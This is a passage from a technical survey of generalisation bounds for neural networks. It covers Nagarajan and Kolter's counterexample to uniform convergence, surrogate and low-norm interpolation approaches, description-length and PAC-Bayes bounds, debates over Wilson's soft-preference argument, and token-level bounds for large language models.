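Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a smaller set of functions would work. They discarded unusual training sets with a total probability of at most δ and kept only the functions that training returns on the rest. This set is much narrower than effective capacity as Arpit and colleagues define it, which allows any data set. It is also as narrow as the method allows, because removing another function would exclude one that training returns on a typical data set.

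They then constructed a problem in which even this set gives a useless guarantee. Each input has a few signal numbers, x₁, and a much larger number, D, of noise numbers, x₂. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₁ = 2y · u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 32/D, so the squared length of x₂ is about 32.

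The model is linear, f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 to raise y · f(x) on all the training examples, which gives

w₁ = 2n · u

w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢ x₂ᵢ

The signal weights add 4y to the score of every example. The noise weights w₂ are a sum of the training examples' noise, so they add about 32y to the score of a training example. A new example's noise is unrelated to w₂, so they add a random amount to its score, with a standard deviation of 1 if D = 1,024n. The table gives approximate scores for examples with label +1.

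| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 | right |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 | right |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | −28 | wrong |

The classifier fits the training set and misclassifies only about 3 new examples in 100,000. Negating the noise in every example of a training set S gives another data set, S′, which is just as likely to be drawn as S because the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero. Yet the function that training returns on S misclassifies every example in S′.

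Suppose we discard at most a quarter of the data sets. The chance that we discard S is at most a quarter, and so is the chance that we discard S′, so at least half the time we keep both. The set of functions then contains the one that training returns on S, which has test error close to 0 and error 1 on S′. A uniform convergence bound must cover the difference between test error and error on the data set for every function in the set and every data set we kept. It therefore has to cover this function on S′, even though training on S′ never returns it, so the bound cannot be much below 1.

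The norm-based bound fails here too. The weights have norm 6√n, the margins are about 36 and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the bound's middle term stays at about 1.9 however large n is.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a data set with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points, which hardly affect test error but make uniform convergence fail.

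The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far test error can be above or below training error. The pairing that breaks the bound has low test error and high training error, which would be harmless in practice. A bound on test error alone would not have to rule out this pairing, but Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques in effect bound both directions. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

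### Two ways to keep uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the learned function h with a surrogate Q, a similar predictor that depends less on the details of the training set. On average,

gap of h = (test error of h − test error of Q) + gap of Q + (training error of Q − training error of h)

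Uniform convergence then only has to handle the gap of Q.

One of their examples resembles the construction above. The inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the label records whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned function misclassifies exactly the opposites of the training inputs, formed by flipping every bit, so it almost never makes a mistake on a new input. As a surrogate, they redraw the first k bits of each training input at random and average the resulting classifiers. The surrogate errs on a given opposite in only about one of every 2ᵏ draws. With 100-bit inputs and 50,000 examples, redrawing 30 bits of each is enough to bring their bound on the gap below 0.001.

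A natural surrogate for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem keeps w₁ and sets w₂ to zero. Its generalisation gap is trivial to bound, and a direct calculation, without uniform convergence, then shows that w₂ rarely changes the prediction on a new input. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original one generalises. Negrea and colleagues accept this, since they aim to separate the part of the explanation that uniform convergence covers from the part that it does not. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops the surrogate approach further. The approach is suited to practical use because a classifier's test error is at most its surrogate's test error plus the rate at which the two disagree, and measuring disagreement requires no labels.

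*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) restricts the bound to low-norm predictors that fit the training data exactly. It studies linear regression with a few useful inputs, very many weak "junk" inputs, and label noise of variance σ². The minimum-norm solution fits the noisy labels exactly, yet its test error approaches σ², the lowest any predictor can reach, because it spreads the noise over the junk inputs, which barely affect new predictions.

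The usual guarantees do not explain this success. The worst gap between training and test error, over all weights with norm no larger than that of the minimum-norm solution, grows without limit as n increases. Even among only the functions that training returns on typical data sets, the worst gap is at least 3σ². To see why, suppose that there are no useful inputs and the labels are pure noise. A predictor trained with the signs of all the inputs reversed predicts −y on each original input with label y. Its squared error on the original data therefore averages 4σ², compared with a test error of σ².

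Zhou and colleagues then considered only the weights that fit the actual training set exactly and have a norm at most α times the smallest possible. The worst test error in this set approaches α²σ², so a solution whose norm is 10 per cent above the minimum has a test error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. Neither a small norm nor an exact fit is enough by itself to guarantee this. The approach avoids Nagarajan and Kolter's problem because the set depends on the training data, so a function that gets S′ wrong is not in the set for S′. Learning theorists have long used sets of this kind for problems in which they expect zero training error.

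This result connects implicit regularisation to a guarantee, because gradient descent from zero produces a small norm, which together with the exact fit bounds the test error. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for linear regression with normally distributed inputs, which recovers the known conditions under which the minimum-norm solution generalises as well as possible. The guarantees for stable minima of ReLU networks also cover sets that depend on the training inputs, but they weaken rapidly as the input dimension grows. None of these results gives a useful guarantee for the deep networks that people train on images.

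### Weighting functions instead of removing them

The finite-class bound gives each of the M functions the same share of the failure probability, δ/M. Nothing requires equal shares. Before seeing the data, choose a weight P(h) for each function h, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and give h the share P(h)δ. Setting Hoeffding's exp(−2nε²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

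test error ≤ training error + sqrt((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The weights P are called a prior. The set of functions may be infinite, as long as it is countable. The guarantee is tight for a function with a large weight and useless for one with a tiny weight, but no function has to be removed from the set. Equal weights on a finite set give the finite-class bound. A hard limit on the model is the extreme case in which P is zero for every function outside H₁.

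A convenient prior comes from description length. Each function is written as a string of bits, so that no string is the beginning of another, and P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)), where ℓ(h) is the length of h's string. These weights add up to at most 1. The table gives the largest gap that the bound allows for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Length of the description | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.03 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
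| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 52.8 million bits (all of Inception's weights, written out) | 19 |

Random labels show how this differs from measuring the whole class. The random labels for CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits of information, so under any prior fixed in advance, a function that reproduces them will almost certainly have a weight of about 2^(−166,000) or less. The extra term is then more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the function's test error. The same network trained on the true labels may return a function with a much shorter description. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity give both functions the same bound, because they measure what the network could have fitted.

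The bound holds even if the prior is wrong or training does not use it, though a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose. It also holds regardless of why training returned a simple function, so it cannot show how much weight decay, the optimiser and the architecture each contributed to that simplicity.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to a distribution Q over functions. In McAllester's version,

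average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + sqrt((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

where KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for functions drawn from Q. If 1,024 functions fit equally well and each takes 10,000 bits to describe, picking one of them at random costs only 9,990 bits, because it does not matter which one comes up.

This framework applies exactly to guess and check. Let P be the distribution of functions that random weights produce, and let Q be the same distribution restricted to functions that fit the training set. Then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a single guess fits. If fitting 50,000 examples took about 2^10,000 guesses, the gap between training and test error would be at most about 0.26. The guarantee depends directly on the volume of weight space that fits the data, not on the number of functions that fit.

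### Wilson's argument for soft preferences

Wilson argues that these bounds, which date from the 1980s and 1990s, remove the mystery from deep learning. They allow a model to be arbitrarily flexible if it prefers some functions to others. He considers restricting the hypothesis class unnecessary and even undesirable, since a restriction can exclude the true function.

He supports this by fitting data from three curves with a polynomial of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with a penalty that rises with the order of each term. With 10 to 100 training points, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others in every case. He also cites networks with a soft preference for symmetry, such as predictions that stay the same when a molecule rotates. These networks often matched those with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the data was only approximately symmetric.

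Wilson's recipe for computing a bound is to train a network with any optimiser, measure its training error and use the size of the stored file as the description length. Larger networks can have good bounds if their trained weights compress into smaller files, and he reports evidence that they often do. He says the reason is an open question. One suggestion is that flat regions of the loss, which allow shorter descriptions, take up a growing share of the weight space as networks grow.

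Wilson draws the stronger conclusion that the implicit bias of SGD probably plays no major role in generalisation. The bounds do not establish this, because they apply to whatever function training returns. His evidence is the full-batch training of Geiping and colleagues and the guess-and-check experiments of Chiang and colleagues. Peleg and Hein later found that SGD clearly beats guessing with a standard initialisation, which counts against his conclusion.

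### How tight the bounds are

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) changed how networks are trained so that the results would have short descriptions. They let the weights move only within a small random subspace, rounded the result to a few distinct values and encoded these efficiently. Their best network for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on test error, which hold with 95 per cent confidence.

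| Data set | Prior fixed before training | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson cites the 16.6 per cent bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. That bound uses a prior centred on a network already trained on part of the training set. The remaining images hardly changed the network, so the bound amounts to testing the network on held-out data. Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that bounds of this type explain little, because they do not cover the learning that went into the prior. The relevant figure for Wilson's case is 58.2 per cent, which is clearly better than the 90 per cent error of guessing but far above the error of a good CIFAR-10 classifier.

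The bounds are more convincing as a comparison between conditions. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, and got a better bound. Shuffling the pixels reversed the order, as it does for actual test error. Shuffling the labels made every bound 100 per cent. Replacing SGD with full-batch gradient descent changed the bound for ResNet-18 only slightly, from 74.7 to 75.3 per cent. That agrees with Wilson about random batches, though not about the optimiser in general.

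Zhang and Louis dispute that a tight bound explains generalisation. They split the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues into the compressed network's training error and a term for its description length. The training error was large and grew towards the test error as they added data, while the description-length term hardly changed on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. They think the bounds mainly measure how much accuracy is lost in compression. Wilson responds to such objections by arguing that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newest bounds need less drastic compression.

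However, a bound for a compressed network does not apply to the original. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem, the simplified classifier without w₂ has a good guarantee, but they show that PAC-Bayes bounds for the classifier that training returns are nearly useless. A function can therefore generalise without having a short description, so a preference for short descriptions does not explain every case of generalisation.

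Better compression would tighten the bounds for large image sets. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first bounds on test error below 100 per cent for ImageNet, but called them "far from tight". The paper suggests that a network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it could be described in 30 kibibytes. By the formula above, the gap would then be at most about 26 percentage points, so the bound on test error would be about 36 per cent, compared with an actual error of 30 per cent. The compressed networks used for the paper's own bounds were about ten times the 30-kibibyte size.

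The difficulty is smaller for language models because they are trained on much more data. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gives non-vacuous bounds, meaning bounds better than a trivial one, for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. Earlier bounds treated each document as one example and became useless for models with billions of weights. The new bounds count tokens instead, using a method that allows for the dependence between neighbouring tokens, so the models need much less compression.

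These results are weaker evidence for Wilson's argument than they seem. If a model has 70 billion weights of 4 bits each and trains on 2 trillion tokens, writing out its weights takes 0.14 bits per token, compared with about 1,060 bits per training image for the small Inception network. If the tokens were independent and the loss lay between 0 and 1, the finite-class bound would allow a gap of only 0.22 between training and test loss, even with equal prior weight on every function the model can express. Real tokens are not independent, and the usual loss has no upper limit, so an actual proof is harder. But when tokens outnumber weights by this much, representational capacity alone comes close to giving a useful guarantee, and there is less need to explain low test error by a preference for simple functions.

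*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a bound that depends on the number of weights per training token, the variance of the loss between tokens, and the performance lost by rounding the weights. When developers scale model size and data together in the usual way, the number of weights per token stays roughly constant and the other two quantities fall, so the bound improves. Later papers extend such guarantees to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) and to models that grade other models' answers (*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, 2026).

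Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that works with functions instead of weights. It uses the probability that random weights fit the training set. In their tests with two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was close to the actual test error, ranked the three data sets correctly and rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. They estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates very wide networks, so the bound doesn't account for what a real network gains by learning its own features. It also ignores the optimiser, so for a ResNet-18 trained by plain SGD on CIFAR-10, it would give the same value for an ordinary initialisation and for Liu and colleagues' adversarial one, although the adversarial one led to a far less accurate network.
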